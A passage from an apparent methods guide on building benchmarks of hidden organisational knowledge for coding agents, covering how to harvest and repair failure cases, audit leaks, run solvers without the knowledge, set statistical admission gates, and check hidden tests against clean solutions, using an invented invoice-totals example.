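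The designer also cannot simply delete the clues, because the code that wraps the questions is part of the working program and the tests need it. A failure can therefore be real, well documented and caused by an unwritten rule, yet still not yield a negative case if a good enough reader can infer the rule from the software itself.

*PRAXIS* also includes a way to produce failures with better records than a review comment. Jiang and colleagues remove the body of an existing function, have an agent write it again from a description, and run both versions on the same generated inputs. They use only functions whose inputs exercise more than 80% of the original's lines. They record every difference in the results with the exact input and both outputs, so a designer can see what the agent got wrong. The differences still need sorting, since some will be ordinary bugs and others will exist because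 the description, which a language model wrote, left out something that a real request would mention.

### From a recorded failure to a case

Suppose the invented firm's repository contains a rejected pull request with a function for monthly totals. The reviewer wrote, "April is wrong again, see how we close March." To turn this into a case, the designer has to reconstruct what went wrong and show that it was the rule about credit notes.

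The designer should first make sure that the failure was real. Mahmud's benchmark pairs each correct circuit design with a faulty one, where "faulty" originally meant that the design had failed its tests. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs turned out to do the same thing as their correct counterparts, and had failed only because of how the simulator handles delays and starting values. The twelve models tested judged these six designs correct in 59 of 72 verdicts. Those 59 verdicts were right, but they made up half of the benchmark's apparent misses.

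The next step is to state the suspected knowledge precisely, along with the default and the result each predicts. Here the rule predicts 900 for April and the default predicts 700. If the rejected function returned 700, that result fits the suspicion, but if it returned 650, something else was also wrong.

The designer then looks for evidence of the rule independent of this failure. Good evidence would be the same correction in other reviews, or older code that already moves early credit notes back a month. A rule inferred only from the rejected change is still a guess. The search should include everything the agent could read, because a rule written in the contributors' guide would not be hidden from the agent.

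A small repair tests the cause more directly. The designer changes only what the rule requires in the rejected function and reruns the tests. If the function now passes, the missing rule accounts for the whole failure. If it still fails, it has at least one other fault, and solvers would be penalized for that too. With two suspected rules, as in the *PRAXIS* example, the designer makes three versions: one with each repair alone and one with both. If only the version with both repairs passes, a failure on this case doesn't show which contract the agent lacked, and separate tests would be better.

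Next, the designer rebuilds the project as it was before anyone supplied the answer. A rejected change never entered the project, so the designer can return to the commit the agent started from. If the evidence for the rule is a change that maintainers merged, such as a person's later correction, there are two options. Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) tried both in *Skill Issue* while turning merged changes into tasks for testing skill documents.

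They first went back to the historical commit before each change. This scattered the tasks over months of the project's history, and in some cases the tests didn't compile because they relied on related changes that hadn't been made yet. Documents written from these tasks also described modules that no longer existed. So they switched to one recent version of the project and undid one change at a time. In a knowledge benchmark, this second approach lets one artefact serve all the cases. With the first, the designer has to check that the rule was already in force at each commit.

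After restoring the old state, the designer removes what people wrote later. Kozyrev and colleagues replace the version history with a single commit and remove links to the original pull request. The pull request's description often reveals the solution, because its author usually wrote it after finishing the work. If no separate problem report exists to serve as the task description, they have a language model rewrite the pull request's description as one and then check the result against the original change for leaks. The check is needed because a model that has seen the solution can easily paraphrase it, and a text scan would miss the paraphrase.

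The finished case then goes through the same admission tests as a planted one, starting with the leak audit. The designer's account of the original failure doesn't replace these tests, because a current solver may easily complete a task that an agent failed a year ago.

Few candidates reach this stage. Kozyrev and colleagues turned 119 of 660 merged changes into tasks in one project and 131 of 452 in another. In a third, only 5 of 203 became tasks, because developers had renamed a package and almost no old change could be undone cleanly. These are ordinary coding tasks that were not required to depend on hidden knowledge. An agent with an empty skill document solved 53% of them across the three projects in the main study, so at least half would not qualify as negatives.

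### Defects from undoing old changes

Undoing an old change in a newer version of a project is difficult because the surrounding code has changed since. Kozyrev and colleagues use three methods, in order of increasing effort. They first try to apply the change in reverse automatically. If that fails, they delete the files the change added and restore those it removed. For modified files that still can't be reverted, they give a language model the current file and the old change and ask it to reconstruct the earlier code. The automatic method was enough for only 146 of the 350 final tasks in the three main projects.

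A dynamic gate, which is a check that executes the code, compares test results from before and after a change is undone. Tests that used to pass but now fail become the hidden tests for the task. The task is dropped if no test fails or if failures spread well beyond the change.

This gate let through many tasks that the language model had damaged. Kozyrev and colleagues later ran a static check on a pool of 280 tasks from one project, and it rejected 56 (20%), 36 of which had already passed the dynamic gate. The check looks for two kinds of defect. Of the rejected tasks, 30 had only the first kind, 20 had only the second, and 6 had both.

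They call the first defect an *unimported symbol*. An import line at the top of a file lets its code use functions from other files. When the language model undid a change, it sometimes removed an import that the remaining code still needed. The project then no longer compiled, so the tests failed. The gate counted this as proof that the tests depend on the change, although they may not test it at all. Rejecting every task that fails to compile could also discard valid tasks, because a legitimate hidden test may call a function that the reversal was supposed to remove.

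In a knowledge benchmark, this defect could mislead the designer. A solver that doesn't repair the import fails for a reason unrelated to the rule, and one that repairs it may pass without knowing the rule if the tests don't depend on that knowledge.

The second defect is a *stranded fix*, where the language model removed the only call to a function but left the function in place. For example, the invoice project might have once gained a function named `move_early_credit_notes_back`, which contains the three-day limit. If the reversal deletes the call but not the function, the totals go back to the default and the tests fail as they should, but the answer is still in the file under a descriptive name. A solver only has to notice that the function is unused and call it.

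The stranded fix is a leak that the dynamic gate can't detect, because the gate checks only whether the tests fail. A scan for the constant would find the 3 in the function, but only if someone thought to search the rebuilt project for it. Looking for private functions that nothing calls is a better check, and it works without knowing the rule.

The 20% comes from one intermediate pool in one project, so other projects may have quite different rates. The static check covers only these two defects, so others could have got past both checks, such as a comment that describes the removed behaviour or an unused setting that controls it. Harvested cases therefore need at least two inspections after a reversal, one by running the code and one by reading it.

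### Whether planted cases are less realistic

Because so few harvested cases survive, a designer might prefer to plant every rule. The usual objection is that artificial cases are easier than real ones. Mahmud's benchmark compares the two directly, though its cases involve faults in code rather than hidden knowledge.

In the benchmark, a language model reads a specification and one circuit design and judges whether the design is correct. Mahmud had two faulty versions of each of 42 designs. One contained a real bug, meaning a mistake a language model made while trying to write the design. The other contained a synthetic bug, made by changing a single operator or similar detail in the correct version. Twelve models reviewed both versions, which gives 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the real bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the synthetic one in 9 (1.8%).

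Mahmud suggests that a single swapped operator is easier to spot than a language model's own mistake, because the model generated the code around its mistake to look right. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the size of the difference is uncertain. The 504 verdicts concern only 42 designs, so a few deceptive bugs could account for many of the misses. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, produced about half the misses in the larger set of 114 designs. Still, the difference was in the same direction for ten of the twelve models.

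The result is a good reason not to estimate how well reviewers find real bugs by testing them on mechanical ones, but it does not show that planted rules make easy cases. A reviewer can find a synthetic bug by reading carefully because it leaves a visible flaw in the code, whereas a planted rule leaves none. The uninformed solver's function for monthly totals is correct by every ordinary standard, and rereading it won't reveal the three-day limit. A designer can make a planted rule as hard to guess as necessary, so the pass rate without the knowledge is not evidence of how realistic the case is.

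Realism matters more once the solver has the knowledge. In the tasks by Tian and colleagues, a document of a few kilobytes contains all the conventions the solver needs. The contracts in the *PRAXIS* example connect several parts of a program, and a developer has to recognise that they apply when writing a function that doesn't mention them. An agent given both kinds of rule in writing might follow the planted one perfectly and still overlook the real one. High scores on planted cases could therefore overstate how well the agent uses company knowledge.

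A designer could test this by copying Mahmud's matched design. Each codebase would supply two cases, one with a planted rule and one with a harvested rule, and the same solvers would attempt both with and without the relevant document. If the solvers fail both cases without the document but apply the planted rule more reliably when they have it, the planted cases make the job look easier than it is. If they do equally well on both, the designer has some grounds for using planted cases, which take less work to build.

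## Running capable solvers without the knowledge

After searching a case for leaks, the designer gives it to capable solvers without the knowledge artefact. In the invoice case, if some of them still return the firm's totals, the case doesn't need the artefact. If they all return the default totals, the designer has to decide how many such failures are enough to conclude that it does.

The method comes from research on language datasets. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled about two thirds of one well-known dataset correctly, twice what guessing would achieve. Poliak and colleagues published similar baselines for ten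 datasets in the same year. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed the passages from reading tests. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested models on visual questions without the images, and when they built their benchmark MMStar, they dropped questions that language models could answer that way.

Researchers trained the early baselines on many examples from the same dataset, so the baselines could learn its patterns, unlike a language model that attempts a single case without examples. If every hidden rule in a benchmark moves an amount to an earlier period, a solver that has seen ten cases with their answers may guess the answer to the eleventh. A designer can test for this by giving one baseline solver a few other cases with their reference solutions, but nothing that states the rule for the case being tested.

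### Withholding the rule and nothing else

Agents can get the withheld information from sources other than the document. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe a protocol for comparing agents with and without skill documents. They have not published results yet, but their rules for the runs without skills cover most of these sources.

Memory is the easiest source of leaks to overlook. Many harnesses automatically load instruction files and notes from earlier sessions. An informed run might save the rule that early credit notes belong to the previous month, and the next uninformed run would then start with it. A designer who keeps notes on the benchmark in a personal settings file could leak the rule the same way. Dong and colleagues therefore start each run with a new session, a new working folder and an empty memory. Runs share no history or cache folders, and nothing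 one run produces goes into a later one.

They also cut off the open internet, because a firm's private rule will be online once somebody publishes the benchmark, even if it wasn't when the designer built the case. In every condition, the solver's environment can reach only the service that runs the model and any outside services that the task declares, such as a database of crystal structures. If a run tries to reach a blocked source, they flag it and don't count its result.

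Everything else stays the same in both conditions: the prompt, the input files, the tools and their versions, the model version, and the limits on time, tokens and rounds of work. Dong and colleagues set the list of permitted tools by task rather than by harness. Otherwise, a harness with more built-in tools would seem to benefit less from the documents only because it needed them less.

They repeat any run interrupted by an outside fault, such as a network error or a crashed program. This matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark because a crash looks like a failure. The designer of a negative case hopes for failure, so nobody has much reason to investigate it.

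Where they can, they set the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to 0 and fix the random seed. This suits a comparison better than an admission test, because if repeated runs are nearly identical, ten failures provide little more evidence than one. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also used temperature 0 in *SkillLearnBench*, a benchmark of methods for writing skill documents automatically, and accuracy still varied between trials. But a designer who wants to know how often uninformed solvers pass should use the settings that ordinary users have.

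### Getting an answer out of an uninformed solver

A solver that refuses to answer also fails the hidden tests. Its refusal shows that it noticed something was missing, but not what it would have done by default. Refusals are especially likely when the instruction visibly refers to missing material.

CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,899 tasks, each with a "context", a text that supplies new knowledge, such as the legal system of an invented country. Although the context contained everything the models needed, they sometimes refused to answer, typically on the grounds that information was missing. These refusals made up between 0.3% and 3.3% of failures, depending on the model. A model that receives the task without the context has a much better reason to refuse.

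Tian and colleagues' fallback clause prevents refusals but gives the solver a hint that a specification exists. A designer can avoid the hint by stating in the standing instructions for all cases, with and without the artefact, that nobody is available for questions and that the solver should complete the task using its best judgement. The designer can ask what the solver assumed after it has submitted its work. Asking earlier might prompt it to consider month-end rules it would otherwise have ignored.

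The designer then sorts the failed runs. In the invoice case, totals other than the default may come from a wrong guess about the firm's rule or from a bug. Some runs will end in a refusal, a question or no file. A failed run supports the claim that the solver lacked the rule only if its solution worked but applied the default or a wrong guess. If nine of twelve failures are refusals, the designer has only three useful runs.

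### Which solvers to use

The claim concerns competent solvers, so the designer should use the strongest available. A weak model might fail because it can't parse the dates.

It is better to test with several model families than with one, because a convention missing from one model's training data may appear in another's. Dong and colleagues plan to use eleven models from eight providers: the two most capable from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one open-weight model, which anyone can download, from each of five Chinese companies. Each model will run in all four harnesses, three times per condition. That comes to 132 runs per task in the condition without skills and with memory off. They have four tasks so far, and a designer with hundreds of candidate tasks could hardly do as many runs for each.

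The designer can save runs by first running each strong model once and dropping every case that any of them solves through general competence. They then use the remaining runs on the models most likely to succeed. Trying many models catches cases that one of them solves reliably. Repeated runs of the same model also catch cases that it solves only occasionally.

The solver also needs enough time. One task in *SkillLearnBench* is to adjust a computer model of a lake until its predicted temperatures are close enough to measurements, within 100 turns and 1,800 seconds. The agent passed none of the five versions without a skill and four with a human-written skill. This difference doesn't clearly show that the agent lacked knowledge, because some skills written by language models also described the procedure correctly. The agent followed them closely, yet even the best method for writing skills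 achieved only 17%. Zhong, Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to code in the human-written skill that runs the search and calculates the errors. Without that code, the agent has to improvise, and it runs out of time or gets the calculation wrong.

Much of what the agent lacked was therefore ready-made code rather than a rule. A designer can check for this by giving the uninformed solver several times the usual budget. If the solver then passes, the budget limit caused the failure.

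### When to ask people

Human outsiders are needed because models can all lack the same skill. Suppose every model counts a credit note in the month of its date, but practising accountants would suspect a month-end rule and look for evidence of one in last year's figures. Then the models failed because they lacked ordinary professional skill. Human outsiders are also needed when the designer wants to make a claim about people, such as that a new employee would get the totals wrong.

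Dou and colleagues did not test people on CL-bench. They point out that the experts who wrote the material already know the answers, while other people may lack the background to understand it. They suggest that later work give novices in a field a fixed amount of study time. For the invoice case, outsiders are easier to find because any accountant or programmer from another firm would do.

The main obstacle to using human solvers is the time they need. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked 290 multiple-choice problems by solving them independently, which took 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per problem. A task with files and code would usually take longer. Most designers will therefore have to test people on only a sample of cases, preferably those where the models' failures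 look least like the expected default.

### When the solver can find the rule in the files

A "knowledge-free" solver is one that the designer hasn't given the hidden knowledge, but it may still acquire that knowledge during its run. For example, an agent that can open files may find the rule in them. If it does, the case is not a negative case, even if most solvers fail it.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues took a travel-planning task from an earlier benchmark. The original skill mainly explained how to run scripts that came with the task. A capable agent can learn this by reading the scripts, so withholding the skill hid almost nothing from it. They replaced the skill with advice on how to plan a trip that meets all of a traveller's constraints. Even then, the agent solved two of the five versions of the task without this advice and three with it.

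An agent that has access to a rule may still overlook it, so ordinary runs can make a rule look better hidden than it is. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fails most CL-bench tasks even though it has the context, in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. More than half of the grading criteria concern local rules, such as requiring a log to contain an exact warning text when an event number is missing. Almost all of these rules can be traced to the context, but only 23.3% can be inferred from the user's question.

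GPT-5.1 was then told to list the local rules before answering, check its answer against the list, and repair it. The lists covered 94.4% of the criteria of this kind, and the share of solved tasks rose from 22.55% to 28.14%. So GPT-5.1 could find most of the rules when told to look for them, but often broke some when it simply answered the question.

A designer can use the same technique to check a candidate case by instructing one extra baseline solver to list every convention it can find in the files before it starts. If this solver passes and the others fail, the files contain the rule, and the case tests how carefully an agent reads. The designer then has to remove the traces of the rule or drop the case. These runs are in addition to the ordinary baseline runs, whose prompt has to match the one in the informed condition.

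### What a pooled failure rate can hide

Dou and colleagues checked whether CL-bench tasks depend on their contexts. They removed the contexts from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, which had scored highest with the contexts. It solved 0.9%, or about nine tasks. They don't report how many times it attempted each task, how they worded the prompt, or how many failures were refusals.

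This is good evidence that models can't do well on CL-bench from general knowledge alone, but much weaker evidence about why the model failed any particular task. With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved only 23.7% of the tasks, so roughly three quarters failed in both conditions. For those tasks, the missing context may have been the only obstacle or one of several.

Strict grading also lowers the rate, because an answer has to meet all of a task's criteria, and a task has 16.6 on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 with the context met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. Without the context, it could have met many criteria and still solved almost no tasks. The share of criteria met without the context would show how much it could guess, but Dou and colleagues report only the share of tasks solved. A designer of negative cases can avoid this uncertainty by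 grading the hidden rule separately. In the invoice case, one check would compare the March and April totals, and another would test the file format and the months that the rule doesn't affect.

A pooled rate can also hide very different collections of tasks. If the model attempted each of the 1,000 tasks once, any of the following would produce about nine passes:

- The model always solves 9 tasks and never solves the other 991.
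- It solves 45 tasks in a fifth of its attempts and never solves the other 955.
- It solves every task in 0.9% of its attempts.

In the first collection, the designer can delete the nine solved tasks and is left with good negatives. In the last, every task is already a good negative. But if 45 tasks each have a pass rate of 0.2, about 36 of them will fail their single run and stay in the benchmark, indistinguishable from the rest. In every case, the other 899 tasks in CL-bench were never run without their context.

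Dou and colleagues want to know whether models learn from the contexts, so a few such tasks hardly matter. But a designer who plans to interpret individual failures needs to run each case repeatedly.

### A gate for each case

Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested each case separately. *SkillLearnBench* has 100 instances, which are versions of 20 tasks with different data or wording. They kept an instance only if an agent without a skill passed it at most five times in ten attempts. The same or a stronger model also had to solve it at least once with the human-written skill.

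They excluded tasks that an agent could do with abilities it already had, such as finding fake references in a bibliography, which takes only a web search and a comparison. Before excluding a task, they checked that other versions of it were also easy. For the bibliography task, they tried similar bibliographies, reworded and shortened the instruction, and added references that are hard to find, such as posters and blog posts.

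The same variations in wording also help explain failures. If solvers fail the invoice case but pass when the instruction asks for totals "for each accounting month", the new wording may have hinted at the hidden rule. If they fail only when the instruction is very short, they may have misunderstood the request. When a case depends on the hidden rule, solvers who don't know it should give the default answer under any fair wording.

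A limit of five passes in ten attempts is loose. An instance that the agent solves in 30% of its attempts has a 95% chance of getting through, and one that it solves in half has a 62% chance. The effect is visible in the published results, where the agent ran once per instance without skills. It solved no instances of 13 tasks, but 17% to 40% of the instances of each of the other seven.

This does little harm in *SkillLearnBench*, which measures how much different methods improve an agent's results. An instance that the agent solves 40% of the time still leaves room for improvement. But in a benchmark of hidden knowledge, a pass on such an instance would be poor evidence that the agent had the knowledge.

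### How many runs a case needs

A stricter rule is to admit a case only if every uninformed run fails. If an uninformed solver passes a case with probability *p* on each of *n* independent runs, the case is admitted with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True pass rate *p* | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 14 runs | 29 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 49% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 59% | 35% | 23% | 4.7% |
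| 0.2 | 51% | 33% | 11% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 3.1% | 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

A few runs are enough to catch a case that solvers pass half of the time. If the pass rate is 20%, five runs will all fail one time in three, and the designer needs 14 runs to reduce this chance below 5%. If the pass rate is 10%, the designer needs 29 runs. Five failures in five runs are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true pass rate as high as 45%. Fourteen failures in 14 runs lower that limit to 19%.

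The quality of the admitted set also depends on the candidates. Suppose a designer has 100, of which 30 have a pass rate of 0.2 and the other 70 can't be solved without the knowledge. All 70 get through, along with some of the 30:

| Runs per candidate | Solvable cases admitted | All cases admitted | Solvable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.4 | 85.4 | 18% |
| 5 | 9.8 | 79.8 | 12% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 73.2 | 4.4% |
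| 14 | 1.3 | 71.3 | 1.9% |

With five runs, about one in eight admitted cases is solvable without the knowledge. If there were 60 solvable candidates instead of 30, the share would be one in three, and with only ten, it would be about one in 28. A good guessability check therefore saves many runs at this stage.

This is hard to see from the average score. An uninformed solver would score about 2.5% on the 80 cases admitted after five runs, which looks excellent even though the solver passes ten of those cases a fifth of the time and never passes the other 70.

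Running each of 100 candidates 14 times would take 1,400 runs, but the designer can stop testing a case once a run passes. The solvable cases then need fewer than five runs each on average, and the total falls to about 1,120.

A gate of zero passes also rejects some good cases. In the version of the invoice case with credit notes dated 3 and 4 April, the chance of a lucky guess was 0.02, so there is a 25% chance that at least one of 14 runs passes and the case is rejected. The designer could instead allow up to one pass in 22 runs, which admits 93% of cases with a pass rate of 0.02 and still rejects 95% of those with a pass rate of 0.2. Reading the record of any run that passes also helps to distinguish a lucky guess, such as "I'll assume a three-day grace period", from a leak, such as a limit the solver worked out from last year's totals.

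These figures assume that every run has the same chance of success, which is not true when the runs come from different models. Suppose the designer runs five models three times each, and only one of them can ever solve the case. If that model succeeds in half of its runs on average, there is a 13% chance that all 15 runs fail and the case passes the screen. If it succeeds in a fifth, the chance is 51%. For a claim about a particular model, only that model's runs count towards *n*. Failed runs also cannot rule out a method that none of the solvers tried, however many runs there are.

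### Testing the survivors again

Each admitted case has an observed pass rate of zero over five runs because the designer threw out every case with a pass. The designer therefore can't report this zero as *p*₀, the pass rate without the knowledge. An estimate of *p*₀ has to come from new runs that weren't used to select the cases.

In the example with 80 admitted cases, five new runs of each would produce about ten passes in 400 attempts, spread over six or seven cases. Deleting those cases and reporting zero from the same runs would repeat the mistake. The designer can either keep all the cases and report the 2.5% pass rate, or delete the cases that passed, run the remaining ones again, and report the new result.

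Selecting cases because a model fails them also affects later comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used an algorithm to remove easy examples from language datasets. They repeated this with 18 models as the adversary, the model they filtered against. The remaining examples were harder for all models, and stronger adversaries made them harder still, but the choice of adversary could change how the evaluated models ranked. In smaller experiments on two datasets that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model did disproportionately badly.

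A knowledge benchmark has the same problem. Suppose model A can guess 30 of 100 candidate cases, each with a pass rate of 0.2, and model B can guess a different 30 at the same rate. The designer runs only model A, 14 times per case, and drops any case it passes. This removes nearly all the cases that A can guess and none of those that only B can guess. On the 71 remaining cases, A scores about 0.4% without the knowledge and B about 8.4%. If the benchmark tests memory, and both models recall the right rule half of the time and always apply it correctly when they do, A scores about 50% and B about 54%, although B's memory is no better.

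Using several model families and dropping every case that any of them solves reduces this effect, but only for the models the designer used. The benchmark's documentation should name those models so that readers can be suspicious of a small gap between one of them and a model that wasn't used. Leaving the selection models out of the ranking is better still, though this is hard when they are the strongest available.

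Phang and colleagues also found that their filter favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the examples with the most disputed answers. The equivalent in a set of negatives would be cases that solvers fail because the task is ambiguous or the expected answer is wrong.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Islam and colleagues had experts inspect problems that at least one of their two strongest models had answered incorrectly, reasoning that a wrong answer key can make a good model look wrong. Two of the 88 keys they inspected were wrong, compared with three of 202 in random samples. The rates are similar, though there are too few errors to measure the difference well. But these problems had already gone through several rounds of automatic checking and repair. A designer who has checked the candidates less thoroughly should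 expect more broken ones among the survivors.

### When a verdict expires

These results apply to the models, harnesses and budgets the designer used. GPT-5.1 produced the 0.9% in CL-bench, but the models Dong and colleagues plan to test include the much newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A stronger model may be better at finding traces of a rule in the files or at working out a procedure unaided. For each admitted case, the designer should therefore record the date of the runs, the model and harness versions, the budget and the number of valid runs.

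The other reason to test again is that the answers have been published. Dou and colleagues wrote or chose their contexts so that models would not have learned the content in training, and then released the data. A later model's training data may include the laws of the invented country.

Islam and colleagues use a test that could help detect this. They hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. The exact wording of a wrong option is hard to deduce, so a model that often reproduces it has probably seen the question before. For a hidden rule, the designer could remove an arbitrary detail from the artefact, such as the number of days, and ask a new model to fill in the blank. A model that does much better than chance over many cases has probably seen the artefacts. A low score is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model may fail to recall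 a detail when asked directly and still use it in a task.

The simplest protection is to keep the knowledge-free condition in the benchmark permanently. Anyone who evaluates a new model then runs it with and without the artefact and publishes both rates. Dong and colleagues plan to do this for every combination of model and harness. If a new model passes a case without the artefact, the designer can withdraw the case, or change the arbitrary detail, for example from three days to four, and repeat the admission tests.

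## Checking the hidden tests against clean solutions

Uninformed solvers failed the invoice case in all 14 runs, but not necessarily because of the three-day rule. A bug or a faulty hidden test could also be the cause, and sorting the failed runs by hand doesn't always reveal it.

A clean idiomatic solution makes the cause of a failure easier to find because it meets every requirement in the instruction. If it fails, the hidden tests require something the instruction doesn't state, and the failing check shows what that is. If it passes, the case doesn't test the rule, and the designer has to repair or reject the case even if every baseline solver failed.

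Pass rates alone can make a broken case look like a good negative. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks submitted to a benchmark for command-line agents, including those reviewers rejected. On average, agents succeeded in 64% of attempts at tasks rejected as too easy, but in only 10% of attempts at tasks rejected because the tests fitted one solution too closely or because the task was too hard. Choosing negatives by low pass rate would therefore remove the easy tasks but keep the badly tested ones.

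### Only one unstated requirement

*Relic* (2026), a paper on collaboration between agents, says that designers of ordinary benchmarks may hide test inputs but not requirements. If a specification asks for correct handling of JSON, a common data format, the hidden tests can use any valid JSON file, but they can't also require support for YAML, another format. Likewise, if the specification asks for an error log, the tests can't require an exact wording that was never published.

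A knowledge benchmark is designed to break this principle for one requirement, the hidden rule, but should follow it for all the others. The clean-solution test checks whether the benchmark follows it for those other requirements.

The rule must also add to the instruction without contradicting it. If the instruction said to count every document in the month of its own date, the default totals would be right and the firm's totals wrong. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* dropped 18 of the 275 tasks that reached test construction because the reference solution conflicted with the task statement.

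### Writing and checking the clean solutions

The clean solutions should come from people or models who have seen the instruction and the supplied files, but not the rule, the reference solution or the hidden tests. The designer is a poor choice because they know the answer. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* describes an author's solution that cleans up misspelt invoice data by counting how many letters differ. It works because the author also chose the misspellings, and it could easily have failed on other typos.

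If a baseline run returned the default totals and its code has no bugs, the designer can reuse that code as a clean solution. Solutions from one model may share the same habits, though, so it helps to add some from other model families or from a person.

The solutions should differ in choices that the instruction leaves open. For example, a month without documents could appear with a total of zero or be left out. If the hidden tests accept only one of these, they contain a second unstated requirement.

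The designer then has to confirm that each solution meets the stated requirements. The hidden tests can't do this because they are what the designer is trying to check. Instead, the designer can prepare invoice lists with no credit notes in the first three days of a month, so that the rule makes no difference. Somebody who doesn't know the rule works out the expected totals from the instruction. Running all the clean solutions on the same randomly generated lists also helps. If two disagree, either one has a bug or the instruction is ambiguous.

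Before running the hidden tests, the designer labels each check as a *stated check*, which follows from the instruction, or a *rule check*, whose expected result depends on the hidden rule. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in a game engine, similarly maps 1,032 of its 1,114 tests to requirements. Of the 821 submissions that built, ran and failed at least one test, 819 failed a test with a named requirement. That is good coverage for an ordinary benchmark, but a knowledge benchmark needs a label on every check. If a clean solution failed one of the 82 unmapped tests, the designer would have to guess whether that test depended on the hidden rule.

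### The smallest edit that adds the rule

Each clean solution should pass every stated check and fail every rule check. The designer then adds the rule to the same solution, changing as little as possible, and runs the tests again. In a typical invoice function, one line takes the month from the document's date. The edit adds a condition after that line to use the previous month for credit notes dated in the first three days of a month.

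If the edited version passes everything, the rule alone explains the earlier failure. The designer would repair a rejected pull request in the same way, but a rejected function may contain other faults, while the clean solution has already passed every stated check.

If the edited version still fails, a rule check depends on something besides the rule. For example, it may call a helper function, `accounting_month`, that exists only in the reference solution.

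The size of the edit is informative too. One clean solution might read documents in date order and write out each month's total as soon as the next month begins. Adding the rule to this program takes more than one extra condition, because February's total isn't final until 3 March. An informed solver who started this way could still fail because restructuring the program is difficult. The case may still be usable, but the designer should expect some informed solvers to fail for lack of skill.

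The solution that a second person wrote from the artefact, to check the expected answers, can serve as a differently structured reference solution. The expected results are:

| Version | Stated checks | Rule checks | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched workspace | At least one fails | All fail | The tests don't examine the requested work, or a working solution is still in the files |
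| Each clean solution | All pass | All fail | A failed stated check points to another unstated requirement. A passed rule check doesn't test the rule |
| The same solution with the smallest edit | All pass | All pass | A rule check demands something besides the rule |
| Differently structured reference solution | All pass | All pass | The tests prescribe names or structure, or the artefact is unclear |

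A failed stated check is usually easy to fix. If one clean solution writes a month as "2026-03" and another writes it as "March 2026", the designer can specify the format in the instruction or make the test accept both. Any change to the instruction requires another leak audit.

### A worked calculation

Suppose one hidden test contains February invoices totalling 1,000, March invoices totalling 500, and a credit note for 40 dated 2 March. The clean solution subtracts the credit note from March and returns 1,000 and 460. Under the firm's rule, the credit note belongs to February, so the correct totals are 960 and 500. The clean solution fails, and the edited one passes.

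Small changes to the test can remove this difference:

| Change to the test | Clean solution | With the rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 and 460 | 960 and 500 | The clean solution fails, as it should |
| Remove the credit note | 1,000 and 500 | 1,000 and 500 | Both pass, so the designer rejects the case |
| Date the credit note 15 March | 1,000 and 460 | 1,000 and 460 | Both pass, so this works only as a control case |
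| Compare only the sum of the two months | 1,460 | 1,460 | Both pass, so the test must compare each month |
| Accept any total within 50 of the right one | 1,000 and 460 | 960 and 500 | Both pass, so the tolerance must be smaller |

The example also shows why one clean solution isn't enough. Suppose each credit note names the invoice it corrects. A programmer might reasonably subtract the credit note from the month of that invoice, because the note reduces that sale. If the note of 2 March corrects a February invoice, this solution returns 960 and 500 and passes without using the rule. The designer can repair the test by making the note correct a January invoice. The alternative solution then subtracts the 40 from January and fails.

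### Gates that use the untouched workspace and a reference solution

Many benchmarks already use a simpler check before admitting a task. The project must fail the tests in the state the solver receives it, and a reference solution must pass them. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) applies such a check to its 80 coding tasks. The untouched workspace must score at most 0.3 on the hidden tests, and it must score exactly 1.0 after a script applies the reference solution.

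Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) used a similar check for a different purpose in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, which compared an agent's work on tidy and untidy versions of six codebases. For each of the 33 tasks, the reference solution had to pass the hidden tests in both versions, and both versions had to fail them without the solution. If a task still didn't meet both conditions after two rounds of changes, they rewrote it by hand or dropped it.

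"Clean" refers here to the codebase around the solution. Still, running one solution in two differently organised codebases is a good way to find tests that depend on internal structure. Trivedi and Schmitt also restrict their tests to the application's public interface, such as a command or a web address. A designer of negatives can do the same, so that the tests don't penalise clean solutions for their internal structure.

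Neither gate shows that a case depends on hidden knowledge. The invoice test without a credit note would pass both. The untouched project fails the test because it has no function for monthly totals, and the reference solution passes because it returns 1,000 and 500. The gates confirm only that the task requires work and that at least one solution can earn full marks, as their designers intended.

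They can also miss the opposite problem, a rule that nobody meant to hide. The requests in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* are deliberately vague. In one, a product manager wants to know whether a new version of a checkout page sells better and asks the agent not to count purchases that happen "long afterward". The agent has to work out the cut-off from the project's files. This takes only general skill if the files support a single cut-off. Otherwise, one careful solver might choose seven days and another thirty, and the tests might accept only one of them. Running the tests on a few clean solutions could reveal this, but running them on the reference solution can't, because it already contains the expected cut-off.

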